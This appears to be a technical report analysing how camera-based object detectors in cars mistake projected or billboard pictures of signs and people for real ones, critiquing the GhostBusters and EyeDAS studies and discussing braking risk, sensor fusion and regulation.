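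The group also chose this threshold using the test images, so the absence of false alarms reflects that choice and does not predict results in another city. Even if they had fixed the threshold beforehand and all 5,108 test images had shown real signs, a result without errors would still be compatible with a false-alarm rate of about one in 1,700. At that rate, a car would ignore about one in every 1,700 real stop signs, which would be a worse problem than reacting to phantoms.

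#### Surfaces in training and testing

A filter could do well by memorising surfaces, for example by recognising a particular brick wall that it had already seen with a sign projected on it. The patent application partly addresses this problem by stating that the test set also contained phantoms on surfaces absent from the training set. The word "also" implies that other surfaces appeared in both sets, and there is no separate detection rate for the new ones. That rate would be more useful to a carmaker, because its cars will mostly encounter walls that the filter has never seen.

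The images are less varied than a reader might expect from their number. The group projected 40 signs onto the nine surfaces, which allows at most 360 combinations. If half of the 25,540 training and test images show phantoms, each combination appears in about 35 images on average, many of them presumably neighbouring frames of the same video. The researchers set aside a fifth of the images for testing. Unless they kept all the frames of each video in the same set, the test set contained near copies of training images.

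For repeating the work, they suggest mounting the projector on the roof of the car that carries the camera, so that the phantom stays at a fixed position in the image and is easy to label. Such a phantom travels with the car, while a sign on a post or a billboard gets closer as the car approaches. If the group recorded its own phantoms this way, the depth network could have learned to recognise a projector that moves with the car, a cue that a digital billboard would not provide.

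#### Why depth helps little with signs

The researchers acknowledge that their depth network is limited with road signs. It should detect a projected pedestrian or car, because a solid one would have parts at different distances. But a real road sign is as flat as a picture of one, so the network cannot tell them apart from the movement of pixels inside the sign's outline and has to compare the sign with its surroundings.

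The pinhole camera formula shows how motion between frames can distinguish a real sign from a projected one. Suppose the focal length is 1,000 pixels, and a real sign stands on a post 20 m ahead and 3 m to the side of the car's path. It appears 1,000 × 3 / 20 = 150 pixels from the centre of the image. If the car moves forward half a metre between two frames, the sign then appears at 1,000 × 3 / 19.5 = 153.8 pixels, a shift of 3.8 pixels. A wall 40 m away, visible just beside the sign, shifts by only 1.9 pixels. If somebody projects the sign onto that wall instead, the sign and the bricks around it both shift by 1.9 pixels.

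A sign that moves with its background is therefore suspicious, but so do real signs that authorities fix to walls and bridges. A filter that must never reject a real sign has to accept all signs that move this way, which probably largely explains why the depth network reached only 15% alone. It was far more useful when combined with evidence from the surface or the light, which could settle the doubtful cases.

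#### The success rate that remains

The researchers gave two figures, 0.01% and less than 1% on average, for how often phantoms still fool the seven detectors after GhostBusters checks their output. Only the second fits the other results. A filter that catches 99.4% of phantoms lets through 0.6%, so even a detector that accepts nearly all phantoms would be fooled about 0.6% of the time. A rate of 0.01% would mean one success in 10,000 phantoms, but the test set had only 5,108 images, including real signs, so a single miss would already be about 0.02%. Most likely, someone mistakenly added a percent sign to the fraction 0.01, which equals 1%.

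#### Phantoms outside the test

The group also tested whether an attacker who knew the filter's weights could alter images to fool it. Across eight standard methods of altering the images, the committee's accuracy was on average more than 50% better than any individual network's. Most pictures that a car passes involve no attacker, though, and differ from the test images in simpler ways.

All the phantoms in the training and test sets were projections, and the real signs came from night drives. A printed advertisement reflects light as a real sign does, and no bricks or leaves show through it, so the light and surface networks lack their usual evidence. The context network might still flag a speed limit in the middle of a lottery advertisement, but on its own it caught only 4.9% of phantoms.

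The patent application claims the method for pedestrians and vehicles as well as signs, but every reported test of the filter used signs. The filter therefore has no measured result for pictures of people, the kind of phantom that made the Tesla brake. Levy and colleagues later included such pictures among the objects they chose for EyeDAS.

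## From a false detection to a braking car

A detector only supplies a list of boxes. Before a car brakes, other software has to link those boxes over time, compare them with readings from any other sensors and work out whether the car is about to hit something. Each step can remove a false detection, but a picture of a person gets through more of these steps than most errors do.

### The steps between the detector and the brakes

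Tracking links the boxes from successive frames, and many trackers accept an object only after it has appeared in several frames. At 30 frames a second, five frames take a sixth of a second, and a detector can easily keep mistaking a printed picture of a person for a real one for that long.

Tracking also estimates how the object moves, which is sometimes more useful. Software that assumes a pedestrian is 1.75 m tall places the half-metre picture, on a bus 10 m away, at a distance of 35 m. If the bus is parked and the car moves 1 m closer, the picture grows from 50 pixels to 55.6 and its apparent distance falls by 3.5 m, to 31.5 m. At a car speed of 5 m/s, this would be a person running towards the car at 12.5 m/s, slightly faster than the fastest sprinter on record. A tracker that checked for impossible speeds could reject this picture, but a life-size one would pass because its assumed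 height is right.

A system that uses only the time to collision would not detect the problem. That time is the distance divided by the closing speed, and the error in the assumed height scales both by the same factor, so it cancels out. The imaginary pedestrian is 35 m away and closing at 17.5 m/s, while the real bus is 10 m away and closing at 5 m/s, so the time is two seconds for both.

If the car has radar or lidar, sensor fusion then compares the camera's detections with those sensors' measurements. Next, the planner predicts where each object will be over the next few seconds and checks whether the car's path crosses it. The planner should therefore disregard a figure on a billboard 8 m from the lane. But a figure on the side of a bus in the next lane may be only a metre from the car's path. A real person standing there might step out, so a cautious planner could slow down even if it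 doesn't predict a collision.

How hard the car brakes depends on which function reacts. TRL, a British transport research company, describes automatic emergency braking as a system that applies the brakes when a collision is imminent and the driver has not acted. Adaptive cruise control, which holds a set speed and a distance from the vehicle ahead, usually reacts earlier and more gently.

A picture of a stop sign avoids most of these checks. A car must obey a stop sign even though it stands beside the lane, so the planner has no reason to ignore it for being outside the car's path. Radar may detect a metal plate but cannot read the word on it. The map and the context check that the Ben-Gurion group proposed could help.

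### Acting on one sensor or waiting for two

Suppose a camera misses 1% of real obstacles, a radar misses 5%, and the two fail independently. A car that brakes when either sensor detects an obstacle misses only the obstacles that both sensors miss, which is 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.05% of them. A car that brakes only when both do misses every obstacle that at least one sensor misses, which is 1 − 0.99 × 0.95 = 5.95%, or 119 times as many.

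False alarms move the other way. If the camera reports a non-existent obstacle in 0.1% of empty scenes and the radar in 0.2%, again independently, the rules compare as follows:

| The car brakes on a report from | Missed, per 10,000 real obstacles | False alarms, per million empty scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Camera alone | 100 | 1,000 |
| Radar alone | 500 | 2,000 |
| Either sensor | 5 | 2,998 |
| Both sensors | 595 | 2 |

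Real sensors do not fail independently. A pedestrian half hidden behind a parked car is hard for both the camera and the radar to detect. If the radar also missed 30 of the 100 obstacles that the camera missed, the either-sensor rule would miss 0.3% of obstacles instead of 0.05%, and the rule requiring both would miss 5.7%. The either-sensor rule still misses fewer obstacles however much the failures overlap, because it never misses more than the camera's 1%, while requiring both never misses less than the radar's 5%.

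Fusion software can also weigh the reports instead of counting them. With the figures above, the camera is 990 times as likely to report an obstacle when there is one as when there is none (0.99 / 0.001). A silent radar divides the odds of an obstacle by about 20 (0.998 / 0.05), so the two together multiply the odds by about 50. If one scene in a thousand contains an obstacle, the probability after a camera report and a silent radar is about 4.7%, which is high for something that might be a child in the road.

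Levy and colleagues describe autonomous vehicles as following a "safety first" policy of treating an object as real if even one sensor detects it. The reasoning is sound, but their evidence that manufacturers apply the policy is weaker. One of the two works they cite appears to be their own group's study of the Tesla, which inferred the car's rule from its behaviour. Manufacturers do not usually publish their sensor-fusion software, and the rule may differ between functions in the same car.

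### What radar and lidar measure behind a picture

Radar and lidar measure the surface a picture is on, not the picture itself, so how much they help as a second sensor depends on that surface.

| Picture of a person | What radar or lidar reports | Result if the car needs both sensors to agree |
|---|---|---|
| Projected onto the road | No object above the road surface | No braking |
| Printed on a bus | A solid object at the distance of the bus | Braking possible |
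| Printed on a roadside billboard | A solid object outside the lane | No braking, if the planner has the path right |

The projection is the easiest case because the sensors give conflicting readings. The Tesla that slowed for a projected pedestrian had a forward radar, so its software evidently did not need the radar to confirm every object.

When a picture of a person is on a bus, both sensors correctly detect an object, and the camera's only error is classifying part of it as a person. The false-alarm figures for the two-sensor rule no longer apply, because they assume that a false alarm requires an independent radar error, and here the radar only has to detect the bus.

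Fusion can make matters worse. If the software matches objects by direction alone, it may assign the radar's distance of 10 m to the half-metre figure that the camera placed at 35 m, which turns a distant pedestrian into a near one. A better algorithm would calculate that a 50-pixel figure at 10 m is only half a metre tall, but that check again fails for a life-size picture.

Lidar can help more than radar because it measures shape. With laser pulses 0.2 degrees apart, neighbouring points on an object 20 m away are about 7 cm apart, so a figure 1.75 m tall and half a metre wide receives roughly 25 rows of seven points. On a printed panel, these points and those around them lie in one plane. On a real person, the arms and chest are at slightly different depths, and pulses that pass the shoulders hit something further away. At 100 m the spacing is 35 cm and perhaps five to ten points fall on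 the figure, too few to judge its shape reliably. Lidar can separate a bus advert from a pedestrian at city distances, but only if the software checks for flatness as well as the presence of an object.

The path check normally rules out a billboard, but a simple version of the check can fail on a bend. On a curve with a radius of 200 m, the lane moves about 9 m sideways over 60 m (60² / (2 × 200) = 9), so a billboard 60 m straight ahead of the car is well clear of the lane. Software that extends the car's present heading in a straight line would still predict a collision with it, and both sensors would detect something there.

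Radar is less reliable for confirming stationary objects. Parked cars, bridges and sign gantries all return echoes, and carmakers have often programmed cars at speed to give stationary echoes little weight so that they do not brake for bridges. People also reflect radar much more weakly than vehicles do. Designers therefore have reason to trust the camera about pedestrians, even though it can mistake pictures of people for real ones.

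### Cases on public roads

The car in David Jones's Sydney video, posted on 27 September 2020, belongs in the second row of the table. Radar would have detected the bus, so its data would not have contradicted the camera's detection.

Andy Weedman's Model 3 kept braking beside a billboard with a stop sign on it. This happened no later than 2022, when Levy and colleagues cited the case. It fits none of the rows, because a car brakes for a stop sign whether or not there is an obstacle, so even a perfectly working radar would have made no difference.

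The London case became public in early 2026 but is probably much older. John McDermid, a professor of software engineering at York, told the story around the time of a press briefing at which he spoke. The briefing was probably on 28 January 2026. According to its summary, Science Media Centre's *Driverless taxis coming to London*, it took place on the day Waymo announced its plans for a London pilot. Visavadia (2026), in *Self-driving cars could arrive by September*, published on 29 January, reported that a Waymo executive had set out the company's plans the day before. The briefing summary lists the speakers and questions but does not mention the bus.

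The advert is the only evidence for when the car stopped. It was for *The Man from U.N.C.L.E.*, released in August 2015. Bus adverts for films usually run for a few weeks around the release, so the car most likely stopped in the summer of 2015. Waymo did not yet have that name, and driverless cars in Britain were research prototypes. If this dating is right, the case is poor evidence about the taxis now arriving in London.

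Retellings have also inflated the attribution. Antena 3, a Romanian broadcaster relying on the Express, credited the explanation to researchers at the University of York. DM News' *Driverless Car Slams Brakes After Mistaking Bus Advert for Pedestrians* credited the Telegraph and added that nobody had reported injuries. Guessing Headlights traced the quotation through the Daily Mail to McDermid's comments to the Telegraph. None of these accounts cites a York study, a test report or data from the car. They rest on the recollection of one expert, McDermid, who is well placed to hear of such events.

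The story is still technically believable. The figures were life-size, so neither their height nor their apparent speed would have shown that they were pictures, and the bus was a solid object at the right distance.

People sometimes make the same mistake. In May 2026, police in Macon, Missouri, received several calls about a man standing in the back of a truck trailer. Jalopnik's *Drivers Call Cops After Being Fooled By A Sticker* reported that he was part of a decal on the trailer's rear doors. The decal showed him beside a stack of boxes, photographed as if the doors were open, and included the lower edge of a door with the company's web address and a warning about wide turns.

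The decal defeats several cues that would normally reveal a picture. A frame around a figure often suggests an advert, but this one looked like a doorway. A pedestrian could not move at motorway speed, but a man riding in a trailer would move exactly as the picture did. The callers still understood the scene well enough to ring the police about the man's safety, but a detector that reports "person" gives the planner no information about whether he is in the road or in a vehicle. For a car following the truck, the distance to the trailer matters more than whether the man is real, and radar would measure that distance correctly.

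### What a needless stop can cost

The main danger of stopping for a picture is being hit from behind. Suppose two cars are travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h), 30 m apart. The first brakes at 6 m/s² until it stops for a picture. The driver behind takes 1.5 seconds to react, then brakes equally hard.

Stopping from 30 m/s at 6 m/s² takes 30² / (2 × 6) = 75 m. The follower first covers 30 × 1.5 = 45 m while reacting, so it needs 120 m. It has the 30 m gap plus the 75 m that the first car travels while stopping, or 105 m, which is 15 m too little.

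The two cars would collide before either had stopped. By the time the follower starts to brake, the first car is 9 m/s slower than the follower and the gap has shrunk to 23.25 m. From then on both slow at the same rate, so the follower keeps closing at 9 m/s (32 km/h) and hits the first car about 2.6 seconds later.

If both cars brake at the same rate, the shortfall is the speed times the reaction time, minus the gap, however hard they brake. A gap of 45 m would have been just enough.

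A short slowdown is far less dangerous. If the first car lost only 20 mph (about 9 m/s) and then held its lower speed, the same follower would match that speed with almost 17 m of the gap left. Many cars that brake unnecessarily slow only briefly like this, as the Tesla did for the projected pedestrian. City buses are an exception, because sudden braking can make standing passengers fall even if nothing hits the bus.

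Now suppose the figure is a real person who appears 25 m ahead of a car travelling at 50 km/h. If the system starts to brake at 6 m/s² after half a second, the car stops about 2 m short of the person. If the system waits another half second for a second sensor or more frames, the car is still doing about 28 km/h when it reaches the person. If the system classifies the person as a picture and doesn't brake, the car reaches them at 50 km/h.

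That half second is a large part of the time available. TRL reports that in London bus collisions with pedestrians, the impact usually comes less than two seconds after the person is first recognisable as a threat. A check on whether something is a picture has to fit into that time, along with everything else the car must do.

If hitting a person is L times as bad as the average needless stop, braking is the better choice whenever the probability of a real person exceeds 1 / (1 + L). With L at 1,000, the threshold is about 0.1%. When the camera detects a person and the radar detects nothing, the probability is still 4.7%, far above the threshold, so the car should brake even though about 95 of every 100 such detections would be false.

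The value of L is a judgement, and it changes with the traffic. A needless stop on an empty street wastes a few seconds, but one on a motorway with a truck close behind may kill people. The car can detect the truck with its rear sensors. The formula also leaves out the risk that people who have had several stops for bus adverts will switch the system off and lose its protection against real collisions.

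Raising the threshold does little to stop false detections of sharp posters, and it would therefore also make the car ignore pedestrians it was unsure about. It is better to lower the estimated probability of a real person only for posters. If a system could recognise that a figure was inside an advertising panel on a bus, and only one such figure in 100,000 was a real person, a car using the same formula would keep driving.

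### Complaints about unexpected braking in the United States

The largest public record of unnecessary braking by Teslas comes from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator. On 16 February 2022, it opened a preliminary evaluation, the first formal stage of its defect investigations, into 2021 and 2022 Model 3 and Model Y cars. NHTSA (2022) listed 354 complaints among an estimated 416,000 vehicles, or about one for every 1,200 cars, and listed no crashes or injuries.

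NHTSA closed the inquiry on 2 July 2026, when it covered about 695,000 vehicles. Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026) attributed the closure to the low demonstrated hazard to drivers. NHTSA's closing document lists no action by the manufacturer, so the evaluation ended without a recall.

According to Mint's *US auto-safety regulator closes Tesla 'phantom braking' probe* (2026), reported incidents fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and three in the first part of 2026, after Tesla changed its software in early 2022. Complaints are a rough measure, because owners may stop reporting a fault they have grown used to or that the regulator already knows about, but such a large fall is hard to explain by underreporting alone.

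The consumer site CarComplaints reported in *Tesla Phantom Braking Investigation Closed by Feds* (2026) that drivers typically complained of losing 10 to 20 mph at highway speed with no vehicle ahead. The cars stayed in their lanes and none came to a complete stop. A following driver with a one-second gap can usually cope with a slowdown of that size, which fits the regulator's low estimate of the hazard.

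None of this shows that the cars were reacting to pictures. Drivers use "phantom braking" for any braking without a visible reason, and the term is unrelated to the Ben-Gurion researchers' "phantoms". A shadow, a bridge, a misjudged car in the next lane or a wrong speed limit in the map could each cause it. The totals include slowdowns regardless of cause, so no share of them can be attributed to pictures.

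Another reason for caution is that NHTSA found the slowdowns happened under adaptive cruise control, including Autopilot and Full Self-Driving, and had nothing to do with automatic emergency braking. A bus advert that looks like a person about to step into the road might trigger either system, but the inquiry provides no evidence about emergency stops like the London case.

CarComplaints also reports that complaints rose when Tesla went from radar and cameras to cameras alone in 2021. The rise is weak evidence that the radar had sometimes prevented braking on false camera detections, and it doesn't show whether posters caused any of the braking. If Tesla's software had acted on either sensor, removing the radar should have reduced false alarms, from 2,998 to 1,000 per million in the example above. But Tesla replaced much of its software at the same time, and complaints also rose after the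 announcement of a 2021 recall over unexpected braking, which would have prompted more owners to report.

### What braking rules and safety standards require

Rules for automatic emergency braking include tests for false activation, but these tests were designed for earlier problems. The US Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard No. 127, which NHTSA issued in 2024, has two such tests. The car drives over a steel plate of the kind that covers roadworks in one test, and between two parked cars in the other. In both, the automatic brakes must not add more than 0.25 g (about 2.5 m/s²) of deceleration.

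The steel plate is a common source of radar error because it returns a strong echo but is not an obstacle. The parked cars test whether the software judges the car's path correctly. Neither test puts a picture in front of the camera, so a car could pass both and still stop for a film advert. Under United Nations Regulation No. 152, which covers emergency braking in many other countries, makers should more generally avoid braking where no collision is imminent. That includes braking for a bus advert, although the regulation does not mention pictures specifically.

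The pedestrian tests in the US standard use mannequins, so a filter for depictions has to reject flat pictures specifically. A car still has to brake for a solid imitation of a person in the road. A filter that rejected everything it judged not to be a living human might fail the test, and it might also ignore a real person who was standing unusually still.

ISO 21448, an international standard published in 2022, covers the "safety of the intended functionality", meaning hazards that arise although nothing has broken. A stop for a bus advert is a good example, because the camera, detector and brakes all work as designed and the result is still wrong. Makers who follow the standard have to identify the conditions that trigger such behaviour, judge the risk, improve the design where necessary, and keep looking for hazardous situations that nobody has thought of. After the Sydney video, a maker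 could hardly claim that pictures on buses were an unknown hazard. But the standard sets no maximum rate at which a detector may report pictures as people.

UL 4600, a standard from the American safety organisation UL for vehicles that drive without human supervision, does not set an acceptable rate either. It requires a safety case, which is a structured written argument, supported by evidence, that the vehicle is acceptably safe in the conditions where it will operate. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents a safety case for the machine-learning part of a pedestrian emergency-braking system, a much smaller task than writing one for a whole driverless car.

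A safety case for a car on city streets would have to include a claim about how the car responds to adverts, and a video of one car passing one bus could not support that claim. The maker would need to know how often its detector mistakes pictures of people and vehicles on ordinary billboards for real ones, how many of those false detections reach the planner, and how many detections of real people any filter also removes.

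## Seven detectors measured on ordinary billboards, 2022

One detailed study, EyeDAS by Levy and colleagues, examined how often object detectors mistake billboard pictures for real objects. They ran seven published detectors on pictures of people, animals and vehicles from real billboards, with no alterations or projected images, then tested a filter meant to remove such pictures from a detector's output. Ben-Gurion University's research database lists the study as a preprint from May 2022, so it may not have been peer reviewed.

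### The pictures and the rates

The images came from seven YouTube dashcam videos, one each from New York, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Miami, London, Dubai and George Town. (The paper places George Town in Singapore, but the best-known Asian city of that name is in Malaysia.) The researchers took 2,000 objects from these videos, about 95% of them real and 5% pictures on billboards. For each object they saved up to five crops, 200 milliseconds apart, starting when a detector first reported it.

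They used 220 of the objects to train the filter and the other 1,780 for testing. The table gives each detector's 2D misclassification rate on the test depictions. Each name gives the detector's design followed by its backbone, the network inside it that turns pixels into features. The last two columns are calculated from the published rates.

| Detector | 2D misclassification rate | Pictures reported, out of 42 | 95% interval |
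|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3, Darknet-53 | 100% | 42 | 92–100% |
| Faster R-CNN, ResNet-101 | 97.61% | 41 | 88–100% |
| Faster R-CNN, ResNet-50 | 92.85% | 39 | 81–98% |
| SSD, Inception v2 | 88.09% | 37 | 75–95% |
| YOLOv3, Darknet-53, "608" version | 78.57% | 33 | 64–88% |
| SSD, MobileNet v2 | 78.57% | 33 | 64–88% |
| YOLOv3, MobileNet v2 | 71.42% | 30 | 56–83% |

The test set appears to have had 42 depictions. The paper does not state the number, but every rate is a multiple of 1/42. For example, 30/42 is 71.428...%, which the paper cuts off at 71.42%. Adding the 70 training depictions would make 112, or 5.6% of the 2,000 objects, which fits "about 5%". Three figures among the filter results, 3.3% once and 10.0% twice, fit a test set of 30 instead. A dataset of exactly 100 depictions would leave 30 after training, so these three figures may come from an earlier version of the experiment.

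With 42 pictures, each picture accounts for 2.4 percentage points of a detector's rate. The 95% interval, the range of true rates reasonably compatible with the count, runs from about 56% to 83% for YOLOv3 with MobileNet. Narrowing it to five points either side would take roughly 310 pictures. The calculation treats the pictures as independent, but one billboard can show several people. A detector that mistakes one for a real person will probably mistake the others too, so the actual uncertainty is larger.

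The two Faster R-CNN detectors differ by only two pictures, too few to rank them. The top and bottom detectors in the table differ by 12. That gap is too large to be chance, because both detectors ran on the same pictures and the top one reported every picture that the bottom one missed. But much of the gap may come from how the researchers collected the pictures.

### The detector that collected the pictures

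Levy and colleagues collected the objects with the best-performing detector in the 2018 paper by Joseph Redmon and Ali Farhadi that introduced YOLOv3. Any billboard figure this detector missed was left out of the dataset. Running the same detector on the dataset would therefore give a detection rate of 100%, or close to it, however many billboard figures it had missed.

Levy and colleagues do not name the variant that collected the pictures, but the rates suggest it was the plain version. In the names of YOLO detectors, "608" usually means that the software resizes each frame to 608 by 608 pixels, which is larger than the common 416 by 416. A larger input generally helps the same network find small objects, yet the 608 version missed nine of the 42 pictures and the plain version missed none. That is hard to explain unless the plain version had an advantage, such as having been used to collect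 the pictures.

Alternatively, the researchers may have collected the data with the 608 version, the most accurate one in the YOLOv3 paper, and later run it again with stricter settings. The first explanation seems more likely, and in that case the 100% is true by construction and does not measure how often YOLOv3 mistakes pictures on billboards for real objects.

The other detectors' rates then measure agreement with YOLOv3. Suppose the videos showed 70 figures on billboards and YOLOv3 found 42 of them, a true rate of 60%. If YOLOv3 with MobileNet reported 30 of those 42 but only five of the 28 that YOLOv3 missed, its true rate would be 35/70, or 50%, but its measured rate would be 30/42, or 71%. The group's earlier rates for projected road signs have a similar weakness. To avoid it, people would have to mark every billboard figure in the videos before any detector ran.

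A low rate is also ambiguous. Standard versions of these detectors have no class for depictions, so any picture they report counts as misclassified. A detector can therefore score low because it can distinguish a picture from a person, or because it is bad at finding small figures of any kind. The table suggests the second explanation, since two of the three lowest rates belong to detectors with MobileNet, a compact backbone designed for phones.

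The paper doesn't report how many of the 1,738 real test objects the seven detectors found, so its results don't show whether the detectors can tell pictures from real objects. YOLOv3 with MobileNet detected 71% of the pictures. Finding 71% of the real objects too would mean it treats the two alike, while finding 95% would mean it has some ability to tell them apart. The paper also doesn't state the detectors' confidence threshold, although a lower threshold would have raised every rate that was below 100%.

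After all these deductions, the weakest of the seven detectors still reported about 30 pictures on ordinary billboards as real objects, and detectors of three different designs made the same error on most of the set. The error was therefore common in this generation of detectors and did not depend on projectors or darkness. Gomez-Donoso, Castano-Amoros and colleagues (2023) came to the same view after reviewing image-based detectors in *Three-dimensional reconstruction using SFM for actual pedestrian classification*. They thought none of these detectors could distinguish a person pictured on a billboard from a real person.

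The share of depictions in the dataset may be as informative to a carmaker as the seven rates. If the dataset is representative, about one in 20 of the people, animals and vehicles that a detector reports on a city street is a picture. Levy and colleagues say the dataset reflects the real distribution, but seven videos are weak evidence for that, and the number of pictures evidently varied a great deal between cities.

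### A filter that compares two frames

After the detector reports an object, EyeDAS crops the object with a little of its surroundings, then crops it again 200 milliseconds later. As the car moves, the street behind a real person shifts relative to the person, while the background printed on a billboard moves with the figure. The filter measures four kinds of change between the two crops, without calculating depth, and treats a large change as evidence of a real object.

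The colour part sorts the pixels of each crop into two groups of similar colour and records the size of the larger group. Suppose a 4,000-pixel crop shows a person in a dark coat in front of a pale wall, with 1,800 dark pixels and 2,200 pale ones. A fifth of a second later, a dark doorway is behind the same person, and 3,000 pixels are dark. The size of the larger group has risen by 800, from 2,200 to 3,000. On a billboard, the wall would still be behind the person, so the change would be close to zero.

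The sharpness part gives each crop a single sharpness score and compares the scores. The edge part maps the outlines in each crop and compares the two maps. The blur part does the same for blurred areas.

All four parts are fixed calculations that need no training, unlike the networks in GhostBusters. Only the classifier that combines their results into one score needs training. It has 25 to 40 small decision trees, each correcting some of the errors left by the trees before it. Because only this small classifier needs training, 220 examples were enough, although the filter did better with 220 than with any smaller set the researchers tried.

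The next table shows how the parts performed alone and together when the filter accepted an object as real at a score of 0.5 or more, the usual default.

| Part | What it compares | Real objects kept | Depictions passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blur | Maps of the blurred areas | 95.0% | 0% |
| Sharpness | One sharpness value per crop | 61.7% | 9.5% |
| Colour | Size of the larger colour group | 54.9% | 0% |
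| Edges | Maps of the outlines | 60.8% | 38.1% |
| All four | The four results above | 96.8% | 0% |

At this threshold, the other three parts together add less than two percentage points to what the blur part achieves alone. Levy and colleagues attribute the blur part's success to autofocus. A real person and the street behind are at different distances, so a camera adjusting its focus sharpens one before the other. A printed figure and its printed background are at the same distance, so they blur at the same time.

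The autofocus explanation is hard to reconcile with the equipment, because cameras built for driving generally have a fixed focus, as do many dashcams. If the cameras in the seven videos did not refocus, the blur part was responding to something else, perhaps motion blur or the changing background. It may work just as well that way, but nobody could then use the autofocus theory to predict how it would perform with a different camera.

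### Two thresholds

In the EyeDAS paper, a "positive" is a real object, so the true positive rate is the share of real objects that the filter lets through, and a false positive is a depiction that it lets through. The terms are reversed in the GhostBusters results, where a positive is a depiction.

At the default threshold, the filter rejected all 42 depictions and 3.2% of the real objects. Out of 1,000 detections with the dataset's mix of 950 real objects and 50 depictions, it would remove all 50 depictions and about 30 real people, animals and vehicles. This tradeoff is worthwhile only if losing a real object is less than about 1.6 times as bad as reacting to a picture, so it is unacceptable for a car that has to brake for pedestrians.

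Levy and colleagues likewise argue that the filter would be impractical if it rejected any real objects, since most objects that reach it are real. They therefore also report a lower threshold at which the filter keeps every real object but lets through one depiction in 42, or 2.4%. The paper's summary uses this result, giving a 2D misclassification rate of 2.4%, down from between 71.42% and 100%.

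The researchers almost certainly chose the lower threshold by looking at the test results. At this setting, the pass rate for real objects is exactly 1.000 for all 15 combinations of the four parts, for every rival method and for every city. A threshold fixed in advance would sometimes have lost a real object, and the paper doesn't describe a separate set of images for choosing one. "No real objects lost" is therefore a condition the researchers imposed, and the 2.4% is the result of imposing it on those images.

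Even if the threshold had been fixed beforehand, zero errors on 1,738 real objects would be compatible with losing up to about one real object in 580. The 2.4% is also imprecise, since one picture out of 42 is compatible with a true rate anywhere between 0.4% and 12%.

The lower threshold also depends heavily on a few unusual objects, as it did in GhostBusters. At this setting, blur alone passes all 42 depictions, blur and colour pass 14, and blur, colour and sharpness pass five. Adding edges reduces this to one. But blur, sharpness and edges without colour pass all 42, because at least one real object scored as low as every picture.

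The filter does better on a measure that doesn't depend on a threshold. The area under the curve (AUC) is the chance that a randomly chosen real object scores higher than a randomly chosen depiction, and for EyeDAS it was above 0.999. The test set allows 42 × 1,738 = 72,996 such pairs, so the filter put fewer than 73 in the wrong order. On these videos, the two kinds of object differed clearly in how much their crops changed, but it is hard to choose the right threshold for a new camera on a new street.

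In the paper's table, all seven detectors have the same rate of 2.4% with the filter added, even though YOLOv3 with MobileNet had missed 12 of the pictures without it. The rates can match only if every detector reported the one picture that the filter let through. That is possible, but the table may instead repeat the filter's own rate for each detector.

### Image classifiers as rivals

Levy and colleagues compared the filter with three well-known image classifiers, VGG16, VGG19 and ResNet50. These had already been trained to recognise everyday objects, and the researchers retrained only their final layers to separate pictures from real objects. Each classifier processed one crop at a time. At the default threshold, VGG19 kept the most real objects, 89.3%, and let through six of the 42 depictions, while ResNet50 kept 76.6% and let through 12. At the setting that keeps every real object,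 VGG16 let through 37 depictions, VGG19 let through 38 and ResNet50 let through all 42.

A version of EyeDAS that compared the raw crops from two frames, without first computing blur, sharpness, colour or edges, kept 74.1% of real objects at the default threshold and passed one depiction. The four calculations therefore improve EyeDAS considerably.

The training data put the image classifiers at a disadvantage to EyeDAS. The researchers had too few depictions for a balanced training set, so they added copies of some, rotated by 90 to 180 degrees. Rotation makes little difference when comparing blur or colour between two crops. But a network given a single image could learn that a sideways or upside-down person is a picture, which would not help it recognise the upright billboards in the test. The networks also had only 170 examples to learn from, because the researchers set aside 50 of the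 220 to monitor training.

The comparison shows that EyeDAS does well with very little data, but not that a single frame contains too little evidence to recognise a depiction. Even with this training, VGG19 filtered out 36 of the 42 depictions using one crop of each. A network trained on thousands of labelled depictions, such as those in the EuroCity Persons dataset, would be a stronger baseline.

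### Other cities and other kinds of object

The researchers drew the training objects at random from the whole dataset, so the training and test sets contained objects from the same videos. To check whether the filter generalized beyond those videos, they also trained it on two cities and tested it on others. At the default threshold, it kept between 94.4% and 99.0% of the real objects in the new cities and passed no depictions. At the threshold that keeps every real object, it passed depictions only in New York, at a rate of 15.4% after training on George Town and Miami and 7.7% after training on George Town and Los Angeles.

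These two rates are consistent with two out of 13 pictures and one out of 13. If New York supplied 13 depictions, George Town must have supplied at least 43, because the researchers required 56 depictions for training and accepted these two cities as a pair. George Town's single video would then account for more than a third of all the depictions in the study. All three reported training pairs include George Town, so we cannot tell from the test how the filter performs without that city in training.

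San Francisco, Dubai and London appear in none of the training pairs, probably because each had fewer than 13 depictions. A perfect result on 12 pictures is compatible with a true error rate above 20%. The test with new cities is encouraging, but it used too few pictures to support the claim that the filter works regardless of location.

The results for new kinds of object are worse.

| Trained on | Tested on | Real objects kept, default threshold | Depictions passed, default threshold | Depictions passed when every real object is kept |
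|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals and vehicles | People | 93.4% | 1.6% | 7.2% |
| People | Vehicles and animals | 71.5% | 0% | 24.9% |
| People and vehicles | Animals | 100% | 10.0% | 10.0% |

Levy and colleagues' own figures show that EyeDAS depends on the type of object it was trained on, although they conclude that it does not. A filter trained only on people rejected 28.5% of the real vehicles and animals at the default threshold. At the threshold that kept all of these real objects, it let through a quarter of the depictions. One likely reason is that a car fills more of its rectangular box than a standing person does. The crop of a car therefore contains less background, so it changes less between frames and looks more like a billboard.

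The exact percentages may be unreliable, because a rate of 24.9% requires at least 169 pictures and the whole dataset seems to have contained about 112. The paper doesn't explain the difference, but the researchers may have counted rotated copies of some pictures.

### Delay, darkness and standing still

The filter takes about 19 milliseconds per crop on a desktop processor. Including the 200 milliseconds between the two frames, its result is ready about 220 milliseconds after the detector first reports an object. Using more frames reduces the number of depictions that pass the filter, but collecting five frames takes 800 milliseconds.

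At 50 km/h, a car travels about 3 m in 220 milliseconds. In the earlier example of a pedestrian who appears 25 m ahead, a car that began braking after half a second stopped 2 m short. If it waited another 220 milliseconds for EyeDAS before braking, it would reach the pedestrian at about 13 km/h. It could instead brake immediately and release the brakes if EyeDAS classified the pedestrian as a picture, but it would then jolt briefly whenever a picture seemed to be in its way. A crowded street adds further delay, because processing ten people takes 190 milliseconds per frame unless the software handles several at once.

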